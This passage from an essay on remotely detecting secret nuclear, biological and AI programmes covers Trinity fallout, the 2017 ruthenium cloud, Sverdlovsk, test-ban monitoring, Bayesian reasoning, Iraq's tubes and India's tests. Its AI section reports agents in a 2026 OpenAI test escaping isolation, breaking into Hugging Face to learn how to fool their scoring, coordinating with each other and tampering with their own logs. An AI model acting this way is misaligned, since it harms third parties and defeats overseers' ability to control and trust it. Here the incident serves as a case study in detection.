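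There is good reason to require disclosure, since a funding agency can hardly judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. There is much less reason to treat a joint paper as a warning sign, because nearly all joint papers have innocent authors. False suspicions also do a lot of harm to a country where more than a fifth of the scientific and technical workforce was born abroad.

They also make intelligence gathering harder. Wagner and Simon argue that the decline in collaboration is "throttling US visibility into China's frontier work". An American chemist who works with a Chinese laboratory knows what it is good at and who has recently left. If the collaboration ends, analysts have to infer these things from papers and job titles. Officials dealing with the Bitterfeld calcium faced the same conflict between denying and watching.

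Wagner and Simon propose sorting research fields into green, yellow and red. A field would be green if the nature, likelihood and consequences of the risk were all low, yellow if at least one was elevated, and red if two were high or the consequences could be catastrophic. Researchers would register their yellow projects. The scheme would be clearer than leaving scientists to guess, but analysts would learn little about the fields that interest them most, because red research would be classified or restricted to Americans. The red category largely follows existing US lists of critical technologies, which include AI, biotechnology and quantum science.

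Some scientists face physical danger. In June 2025, Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists during its attack on Iran. Such killings rest on the same idea as tracking researchers, that a few people have skills their country can't easily replace. A list of those people is useful both for choosing whom to interview in an inspection and for choosing whom to kill in an airstrike. Governments that have seen this happen will be slower to give inspectors the names, and scientists will have a reason to keep their own names off their papers.

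## Which side-effects of experiments can be detected from a distance?

Outsiders can detect nuclear explosions and some nuclear processing from thousands of kilometres away, because both give off energy or gases that are hard to contain. Biological experiments normally release nothing, and AI experiments release little except heat, so outsiders usually notice them only when something goes wrong.

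A side-effect is most useful to an analyst if the experimenter can't avoid it, if it lasts long enough for someone to measure it, and if it identifies the experiment rather than just showing that something happened. Few side-effects do well on all three counts:

| Side-effect | Can the experimenter avoid it? | How fast does it fade? | What does it identify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from a bomb test in the air | No | Over weeks or months | The date and type of bomb |
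| Tremor from an underground test | Only partly | In minutes, though recordings last | An explosion, if the signal is strong |
| Xenon-133 from an underground test | Often | Halves every 5 days | Recent splitting of atoms |
| Krypton-85 from used reactor fuel | With difficulty | Halves every 11 years | Reprocessing, but not its purpose |
| Ruthenium-106 from used reactor fuel | Yes, barring accidents | Halves every year | With other isotopes, the fuel's age |
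| Anthrax from a laboratory | Yes, barring accidents | Tissue samples last for years | The disease, but not where it came from |
| AI agents' activity on other people's computers | Yes, if containment works | When someone deletes the logs | Automated activity, but not whose |

### Fogged film and filter paper

In the autumn of 1945, Eastman Kodak customers complained about spots on unused X-ray film. Julian Webb, a physicist at the company, traced the spots to a batch of strawboard, a stiff packing card, that a mill in Vincennes, Indiana, had made on 6 August. The contamination in the card gave off mostly beta particles, and its radioactivity halved in about a month. This ruled out radium from luminous paint, which Kodak knew sometimes got into recycled card, because radium gives off alpha particles and lasts for centuries. Webb identified the contaminant as cerium-141, which forms when uranium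 or plutonium atoms split.

The cerium came from Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, held in New Mexico on 16 July, about 1,800 kilometres from the mill. Fallout had reached the river that supplied the mill's water. Webb published his explanation in the *Physical Review* in 1949.

The short half-life helped Webb because it meant the cerium had to have been produced recently. It also limited his time, since only about a thousandth of the cerium would have been left after eleven months. He had an advantage over a foreign analyst in July 1945 because, by the time he investigated, the US government had announced that it had an atomic bomb.

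Two years later, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission found that nobody was watching for a Soviet test. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that experts were sceptical about long-range detection. J. Robert Oppenheimer thought that debris from an explosion high above the ground would be too fine and too sparse to collect from a thousand miles away. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of the small instrument company Tracerlab, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into larger particles. During American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, the Air Force collected usable debris thousands of miles from the explosions.

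From April 1949, aircraft carrying paper filters flew two missions a day from Alaska. The filters were unusually radioactive 111 times before the first Soviet test, and each time the cause was natural, such as a volcano. An unusually radioactive filter was therefore very weak evidence of a bomb on its own.

Tracerlab's second test was much more specific. Its chemists dissolved a suspicious filter, separated the radioactive isotopes and worked out from each one's decay when it had formed. A bomb creates them all at the same moment, so the dates have to match. On 3 September an aircraft landed with a filter four times above the alert level. After two weeks of work, Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was off by an hour. Los Alamos and the US Navy analysed their own samples but could date the explosion only to within a few weeks.

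The debris also showed that the bomb probably used plutonium and closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. The scientists estimated a yield of about 20 kilotons from the amount of debris and the weather. The analysts who had tracked the calcium from Bitterfeld for nearly three years never came close to this precision, but they had been trying to predict the bomb, while the debris could only confirm it after the test.

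### Side-effects that engineers can remove

Debris remained the main source of information on Soviet bomb designs until 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. Soviet engineers then gradually reduced the leaks from underground tests. Bukharin quotes a 1965 estimate in which American analysts acknowledged that their account of Soviet weapon technology rested "almost entirely" on tests up to 1962.

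Soviet planners considered visible traces from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov wrote to the police chief Lavrentiy Beria about the site for the first plutonium plant. Cooling towers would give off a lot of steam, especially in winter, so he proposed a site beside a lake, where the plant wouldn't need them. Enemy pilots could use the lake to navigate, but Kurchatov argued that this part of the Urals had many lakes of similar shape. The Soviets built the plant, later called Mayak, beside Lake Kyzyltash.

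The Soviets also hid a change in how they enriched uranium. Gas centrifuges use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, so analysts couldn't detect them even with a good estimate of the electricity supply, which Charles Reeves had used to estimate production at Verkh Neyvinsk. A pilot centrifuge plant had been running at that site since 1957, and a full industrial plant was complete by 1964. That July, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviets had such a large diffusion complex.

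Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge, went home and patented the design in the West. Soviet managers regarded this as plagiarism but did not contest the patent, because a protest would have revealed that they were using centrifuges.

### Krypton-85 and the reprocessing of fuel

To get plutonium out of used reactor fuel, a plant has to cut up and dissolve the fuel, a process called reprocessing. This releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms when atoms split and stays in the fuel until someone opens it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters don't catch it. A plant can trap it by cooling it to very low temperatures, but this is difficult and expensive, and most plants have released it into the air.

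Krypton-85 is a fairly specific sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, because nature makes almost none and a working reactor releases little. But both civilian reprocessing and weapons programmes release it. It also lasts long enough to build up in the air, and large commercial plants, above all the French one at La Hague, have raised the background level across the northern hemisphere. This makes a small plant's contribution easy to miss.

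Close to a plant, inspectors can look for sudden peaks in krypton-85 as the operators dissolve each batch of fuel. From far away, analysts have to use flow accounting. They estimate how much krypton-85 the whole atmosphere contains, allow for decay, and subtract what known plants have released. In the 1980s the physicist Frank von Hippel and his colleagues used this method to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made for weapons. The method works best for a very large programme. If a hidden plant added 5% to the world's releases and the analysts' total was uncertain by 5%, they couldn't tell whether the plant existed.

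Locating the source is even harder. In July 2003 the *New York Times* reported that sensors near North Korea had detected raised levels of krypton-85. Some officials thought the gas might be coming from a second, hidden plant rather than the known one at Yongbyon. No public evidence has since confirmed this.

American efforts to develop such methods exposed people who lived nearby to radiation. In December 1949 the plutonium plant at Hanford processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and released the gases unfiltered so that the Air Force could test its instruments on them. The release, known as the Green Run, spread radioactive iodine over towns and farms in eastern Washington State, and the government kept it secret until 1986.

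### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

At the end of September 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to find ruthenium-106 in the air, at levels too low to harm anyone. Nobody reported an accident. The stations found almost no other radioactive isotopes, which ruled out a reactor accident, since that would have released many. The most likely source was a plant that reprocessed used nuclear fuel, because ruthenium can turn into a gas during reprocessing and escape without the other isotopes.

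Scientists traced the cloud by running weather models backwards from the stations. In November the French radiation safety institute IRSN placed the source between the Volga and the Urals. In 2019 Olivier Masson of IRSN and dozens of colleagues published an analysis of more than 1,300 measurements in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that the release had come from the southern Urals on 25 or 26 September and thought Mayak was the most likely source.

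The scientists also used the samples to estimate how long the fuel had been out of the reactor. A few samples held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with just over a year for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor. The ratio they measured implied two years at most. Plants normally wait several years before reprocessing fuel, so the operators probably had an unusual reason for using such fresh fuel.

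Some scientists think the reason was a physics experiment. An Italian laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain had ordered a small, very intense source of cerium-144 from Mayak to search for a hypothetical particle called the sterile neutrino. Half of any cerium-144 decays in about nine and a half months, so Mayak had to begin with fresh fuel. In December 2017 the researchers learned that Mayak couldn't make a source as intense as they needed, and they soon cancelled the experiment.

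Russia denied all of this. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said none of its plants had had an accident, and Mayak said the ruthenium had nothing to do with its work. Russia's weather service had measured ruthenium at nearly a thousand times the previous month's level in Argayash, a village near Mayak, but said the amounts were harmless and that Romania had recorded more. A Russian commission suggested that a satellite carrying ruthenium might have burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA knew of no such satellite coming down at the time.

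The evidence that the release came from the southern Urals is strong, because the weather models and the Argayash measurement agree. The neutrino explanation is plausible but circumstantial. It accounts for the fresh fuel, the location and the failed order, but no one outside Russia has seen Mayak's records for that week. In 2020 another group, led by Timo Hopp, measured the stable ruthenium in an air filter and found it consistent with fuel from a civilian power reactor rather than one making plutonium for weapons, though this doesn't show what the operators were trying to make.

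### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. An émigré magazine reported the outbreak that autumn, and in March 1980 the US government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. US intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city.

The Soviet explanation that bad meat had caused the anthrax outbreak was reasonable, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and the region had had outbreaks before. New cases also kept appearing for about six weeks, which seemed to fit a supply of bad meat better than a single cloud of spores. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, was among the American scientists who found the explanation plausible in the 1980s.

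A distant laboratory can use the isotopes in fallout to work out when it was released and which direction it came from, but it could not do this with the anthrax. Almost all the useful evidence was inside a closed city, and the KGB took the hospital records. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, and in 1993 they and American colleagues showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in.

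Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and again in 1993, after President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief there in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible for the anthrax outbreak. The team interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city, about four kilometres away. Animals had died of anthrax in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres out. The airport's weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

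Meselson's team published the map in *Science* in 1994. It is far stronger evidence than the number of deaths, because infected meat would have caused illness wherever people bought it, with no reason for the victims to lie along the path of the wind. The explanation took fifteen years because outsiders needed the victims' addresses, which no sensor could have given them. Even then, the map identified the laboratory but not what its staff had been doing that day.

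### How the test-ban network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, operates the only worldwide system built specifically to detect a forbidden experiment. The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the network's 337 planned facilities are running.

The full plan includes 170 seismic stations that detect waves in the ground, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that record very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that collect radioactive particles. Half of these 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases. The remaining 16 facilities are laboratories.

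The different stations make up for one another's weaknesses. Seismic waves from an underground test arrive within minutes, and analysts can locate the test by comparing arrival times at several stations. They can often tell an explosion from an earthquake too, because an explosion pushes outwards in every direction and makes strong compressional waves, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping sideways and makes stronger shear waves. But a mine blast is also an explosion, so analysts can't confirm from seismic waves alone that a test was nuclear.

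Radioactive xenon from an underground nuclear test can be detected from a distance if enough of it leaks out of the ground. It may take days or weeks to drift to a station, and analysts then use weather models to check whether it could have come from the suspected site. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in October 2006. After the third test, in February 2013, the first detection came 55 days later at a station in Japan, probably because the gas had stayed underground at first. Xenon isn't conclusive evidence of a test, since factories that make isotopes for hospitals also release it.

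The network detected all six North Korean tests, and it can also help refute false reports of tests. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw reported that the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, rejected social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

In general, the network can recognise explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit is much lower in some places. According to a report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), analysts may be able to use recordings of earlier tests at a known site to find new ones there of a few tonnes or less. The limit is higher if the tester muffles the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. According to the US National Academy of Sciences, the most effective decoupling on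 record, in salt, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. In hard rock, the reduction would be 20 to 40 times.

### The disputed tremor of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden them using decoupling, which muffles an explosion's seismic signal, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both countries have signed but not ratified.

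Floyd replied the same day that the network "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test at the alleged time, and that closer analysis had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 11 February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had said in October 2025 it would do. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement to rebut the accusation.

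On 17 February the State Department said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 450 miles away (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". He wouldn't say how large the alleged explosion was or whether the government had other intelligence.

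Floyd issued a second statement that day. He said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich time. They were far below its limit, and it was "not possible to assess the cause" with confidence from these data alone. His two statements are compatible, since a signal can be real but too weak to identify. But the first one sounded more reassuring than it should have. The network would have found no recognisable explosion if China had done nothing, and probably also if it had set off a small, muffled test. Finding none therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, which made it weak evidence against a test.

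Yeaw's certainty is no better founded. NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the same signal. It had strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, as an explosion would, but NORSAR pointed out that an earthquake can produce the same pattern when only one good station records it. NORSAR couldn't fix the location precisely. The coordinates Floyd gave for his two events are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's "singular explosion", though such weak signals may be hard to locate. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

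If there was an explosion, its size is very uncertain. NORSAR's Ben Dando told Brumfiel that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without decoupling, and to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it.

Other evidence hasn't settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the images. It found no event at the site in geological databases, only a much larger tremor about 200 kilometres away. A test at Lop Nur would not be surprising, because satellite images show new buildings and at least one new tunnel there in recent years. China also has more to learn from each test than the United States, because it has done only 45 and the United States more than a thousand. But the construction at Lop Nur also makes an ordinary explosion from digging more likely.

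Small tremors are also common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June, using recordings of 76 earlier events as templates to look for weak signals with the same shape. His method found 30 events in the area over the three days, while the official bulletin listed one. He thinks most came from mines and other industry, partly because 20 of them fell within the same nine hours of the day. Analysts would still have to check his automatic list by hand, and he did not identify any of the 30 as a test. His result suggests that a weak signal on a given day is unremarkable in that part of China, and that the case for a test depends heavily on the signal's location and wave pattern.

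The public evidence makes it reasonable to suspect an explosion, but it is weaker evidence of a nuclear one. Nobody has published a measurement of radioactive gas that would show an explosion was nuclear, and it is too late to look for xenon-133, which would have decayed away within months. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so.

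The two governments have since continued to talk in private, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The United States is also trying to improve its detection methods. On 30 September, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China. If chemical explosives can mimic a muffled nuclear test, the two will be hard to tell apart at a seismic station.

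### What AI experiments give off

An AI experiment leaves no dust or gas behind. Analysts can estimate a data centre's heat output and power use, but they can learn anything more specific only from the experiment's contact with the outside world.

Companies sometimes choose to test unreleased models in public. In spring 2024, some unusually capable models appeared on a public website where people compare chatbots, under names such as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Many users guessed that OpenAI had made them, and in May an OpenAI employee confirmed that the model with this name was a version of GPT-4o, which the company had just announced. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can leave more evidence if they use the internet during an experiment, because every service they visit may keep a record. A company can avoid leaving such evidence by keeping its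 models off the internet, as long as they don't find a way onto it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Outsiders could see the effects of an internal test, though they didn't know it was a test.

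Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much the company could infer about an attack from its own records. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions, and it used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours rather than days. It correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and noticed that the system seemed to be based on a tool for security research. But it didn't know which model the system used, and wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions.

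OpenAI was slow to recognise that the attack on Hugging Face came from its own experiment. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI told it who was responsible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

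The admission gave outsiders information they could not have worked out from the attack alone. OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model, with some of their usual safeguards reduced for the test. A rival's intelligence service would have been very interested to learn of the second model. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies at first described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, so establishing even the basic sequence of events required both companies' records.

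The police might eventually have identified OpenAI without its help, by getting records from the other online services the agents had used. That would have taken longer than five days, and it probably wouldn't have explained why the agents attacked. OpenAI itself first said they had been trying to steal the test answers. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, both independent organisations, said instead that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

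METR and Redwood could say this because OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could have counted actions, but it had no way to count the agents that discussed the attack without taking part. Some agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions, so investigators couldn't trust every record.

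OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three researchers worked at the company for a total of six days and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation of itself. OpenAI's own report covered a longer period but left out the exact instructions its staff had given the agents, so readers couldn't judge how much those instructions had encouraged the attack.

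## How confident can an analyst be?

An analyst can seldom be confident from one clue. Secret projects are rare, so even a good test flags more innocent sites than secret ones, and the analyst needs several unrelated clues to make up for this. Calculating the odds is easy, but in some of the best-known intelligence failures, analysts went wrong because they misjudged how likely a secret project was to begin with, or how often an innocent buyer would leave the same clues.

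### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has 1,000 buildings that could house a secret laboratory, and 2 of them do. A computer program searches satellite pictures for unusually large cooling equipment. It flags 90% of secret laboratories, but also 2% of innocent buildings. On average, the search would turn out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
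| Secret laboratories | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Innocent buildings | 20.0 | 978.0 | 998 |
| Total | 21.8 | 978.2 | 1,000 |

Only 1.8 of the 21.8 flagged buildings, or 8%, are secret laboratories. The other 20 or so are false alarms, because the program wrongly flags 2% of the 998 innocent buildings. An official who hears that the program catches 90% of laboratories could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged building is one.

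Odds make the calculation easier to extend. Before the search, the odds that a given building is a secret laboratory are 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. The flag is 45 times as common among laboratories (90%) as among innocent buildings (2%), so its likelihood ratio is 45. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 45 to 499, which is the same 8% probability as before.

Investigators then check whether the owners of the flagged buildings have bought equipment through front companies, which hide the real buyer. Suppose that 60% of the owners of secret laboratories do this and 3% of innocent owners do, a likelihood ratio of 20. If a flagged building's owner has used a front company, the odds that the building is a secret laboratory rise to 900 to 499, a probability of 64%. That would justify an inspection, but there is still more than a one-in-three chance that the building is innocent.

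This step works only if the two signs are independent, so wrongly flagged buildings must be no more likely than other innocent ones to have an owner who uses front companies. Suppose the investigators had instead looked for heavy electricity use at night, which also occurs at 60% of secret laboratories and 3% of innocent buildings. The likelihood ratio again seems to be 20. But many of the wrongly flagged buildings are cold stores, which need large cooling units and run them all night, so perhaps 30% of wrongly flagged buildings show this sign. Among flagged buildings the ratio is then only 2 (60% to 30%), and the chance of a laboratory rises from 8% to 15%. If the new clue is only another agency's report of the same satellite flag, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 8%.

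An unflagged building has only about a 1 in 4,900 chance of being a secret laboratory. But if the program's misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that it has missed at least one of the two secret laboratories. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a particular building is not a secret laboratory, but much weaker evidence that the whole country has none.

In practice, analysts rarely know any of these percentages. They are still trying to find out how many laboratories exist, and they can measure a test's errors only on sites where they already know the answer. The satellite classifier for data centres, for example, had only four small sites in its sample. Analysts can still try a range of plausible numbers and check whether the conclusion holds.

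### The aluminium tubes

In 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy, each 900 millimetres long and 81 across. United Nations resolutions banned Iraq from importing them for any purpose, because such tubes can serve as rotors, the spinning part of a uranium centrifuge. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded, the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

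The CIA's analysts argued that the tubes' alloy was too expensive for rockets and that Iraq was demanding unusually precise dimensions. Iraq was also hiding its role as the buyer. The tubes resembled two early centrifuge designs, one by Gernot Zippe and one by the American physicist Jesse Beams, and a laboratory had spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions a minute.

Centrifuge experts at the Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear laboratories, published their objections the day after the CIA's first report. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. They later added that the tube walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors, and that the alloy would perform about half as well as the materials Iraq had used before. One expert thought the tubes so unsuitable that "we should just give them the tubes". In May 2001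 the department found a better explanation. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used tubes of this alloy and size for an 81-millimetre rocket, and it had 66,737 in stock.

The fullest public account of the dispute is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The Senate Intelligence Committee found that several of the clues fitted rockets at least as well as centrifuges:

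- The estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of a special project. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes, even without the demanding tolerances.
- Iraq used front companies even for everyday goods that it could buy legally.
- To turn the tubes into 32,000 centrifuges, Iraq would have needed 64,000 end caps and 64,000 bearings. The committee saw no reports of Iraq trying to buy them.
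- In 31 spin tests, only one tube reached a centrifuge's working speed without visible damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. A real centrifuge has to run for years.

The committee concluded, as the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports, that the information available at the time pointed to rockets.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, with some modification. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 investigation ordered by the president, argues that analysts concentrated on this possibility and neglected the question of which use was more likely. Iraq's secrecy barely favored either use (a likelihood ratio close to one), because Iraq hid nearly all its purchases. The exact match with the old rocket tubes should have counted heavily as evidence for rockets, because a rocket builder would order those dimensions, while a centrifuge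 designer would have to choose them by coincidence.

CIA analysts replied that the rockets were a cover story. This could explain the match, but it made their theory almost impossible to disprove, because any evidence for rockets counted as evidence of deception. The UN inspectors' case about Iraq's growth medium was much sounder, because it would have failed if the hospitals had really needed 39 tons.

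The CIA also counted the same evidence more than once. Its analysts gained confidence from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which thought the tubes were poor choices for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. Contractors then backed the CIA in a paper they finished one day after receiving the data. They used only material from the CIA, including the Army centre's analysis. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes, without new evidence of what they were for. An official might have counted a dozen confirmations, although much of this material repeated the same evidence, like the satellite flag in the invented example.

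Better evidence was available. Iraq was copying an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the rocket's specifications. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When the committee's staff asked why the agency hadn't consulted the Energy Department about the spin tests, the CIA's centrifuge analyst answered, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

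The CIA had reason to find the tolerances puzzling, because American rocket engineers also thought they were needlessly tight. Before the war, international inspectors traced paperwork showing that Iraqi engineers had tightened them to improve the rocket without redesigning it. The Energy Department's experts were right about the tubes, but their department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, which turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the overall conclusion.

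### The method nobody expected

American analysts had reason to fear being fooled by Iraq. In November 1990 they had judged that it probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they hadn't detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found a very large one. Davis and Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

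Most experts had expected Iraq to enrich uranium with centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it had made more progress with electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, follow a slightly tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The Manhattan Project had used such machines, called calutrons, but the United States later abandoned them as inefficient.

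According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, outsiders didn't look for calutrons because they assumed that no country would choose such an outdated method, and that satellites would easily spot such a large, power-hungry plant if one were built. These assumptions made it seem reassuring that nobody had seen one.

Enriching uranium with calutrons made good sense for Iraq, as a Los Angeles Times article (1991) explained. Scientists had described calutrons more fully in the open literature than any other enrichment method, and Iraq could build them without evading export controls on exotic equipment. States that can't buy efficient equipment because of export controls will sometimes build less efficient machines instead.

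The same article reported a belief that Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of 1991. This seems to have been an overreaction. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq declared that its calutrons had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to 7.2% and 685 grams enriched to 3%. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, while a bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The small output may also have made the programme harder to detect.

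At least one outsider, the physicist André Gsponer (2001), writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he inferred in 1979 that Iraq would choose calutrons. But he wrote his report only in 1995, when Iraq's choice was already public, so his account is weak evidence that analysts could have known. It does suggest that they could have considered the idea.

### India's tests in 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, for the first time since 1974, and American intelligence gave no warning. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* finds that analysts and policymakers throughout the government shared the blame. Analysts knew that India could build a bomb and where it would probably test one, but they also had to predict a political decision, which they could not detect by tracking scarce materials or heat.

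The Congressional Research Service recounts that American agencies had detected preparations at the Pokhran test site once before, in late 1995, and that many observers think diplomatic protests persuaded India to stop. But Indian officials also learned from the protests that the Americans could see their preparations, which gave them a reason to hide the next ones better. In 1998, recent pictures of the site had shown nothing unusual, so none of the analysts who studied images of India were on alert the night the first clear signs appeared.

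The CIA's director asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA* reports that he found the agency had effectively no spies in India, and its analysts were overwhelmed with satellite data. He also found that officials and analysts had expected India's new governing party to drop its campaign promises once in office, as an American party might. The best warning was the party's election manifesto, which promised to make India a nuclear-armed state.

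India had surprised the United States in a similar way in 1974. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an official review that found analysts had produced less on the subject in the 20 months before that test. Policymakers had given it a low priority. Yet in early 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau had predicted that India could prepare an underground test without being detected. If the bureau was right, the lack of sightings was no reason to think India wasn't preparing one.

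### How one mistake leads to another

In all these cases analysts relied too much on what their own country would do. They used the American bomb project as a timetable for the Soviet one, dismissed calutrons because American engineers had abandoned them, and read an Indian manifesto as if it were an American one. A better starting point is the other state's position, including what it can buy, what its scientists already know and what it has publicly promised.

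Analysts also took a lack of evidence to mean that nothing was there in 1990 and again in 1998. Finding nothing in satellite images or purchase records is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a real project.

The lesson analysts took from 1991 contributed to the mistake about the tubes. By 2002 they feared another such surprise, and the WMD Commission found that they had shifted the burden of proof, in effect requiring evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Their fear had raised the starting probability. In the invented example, an analyst who started by giving each building a 20% chance of being a secret laboratory, instead of 0.2%, would give a flagged building a 92% chance without having learned anything more about it.

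Fear can reasonably influence the decision to inspect. Missing a bomb programme may be far worse than wasting an inspection, so it can be right to inspect a building that is only 8% likely to be a laboratory. But the analyst should still tell officials that the probability is 8%, because they may be deciding whether to go to war.

### Is detection getting harder?

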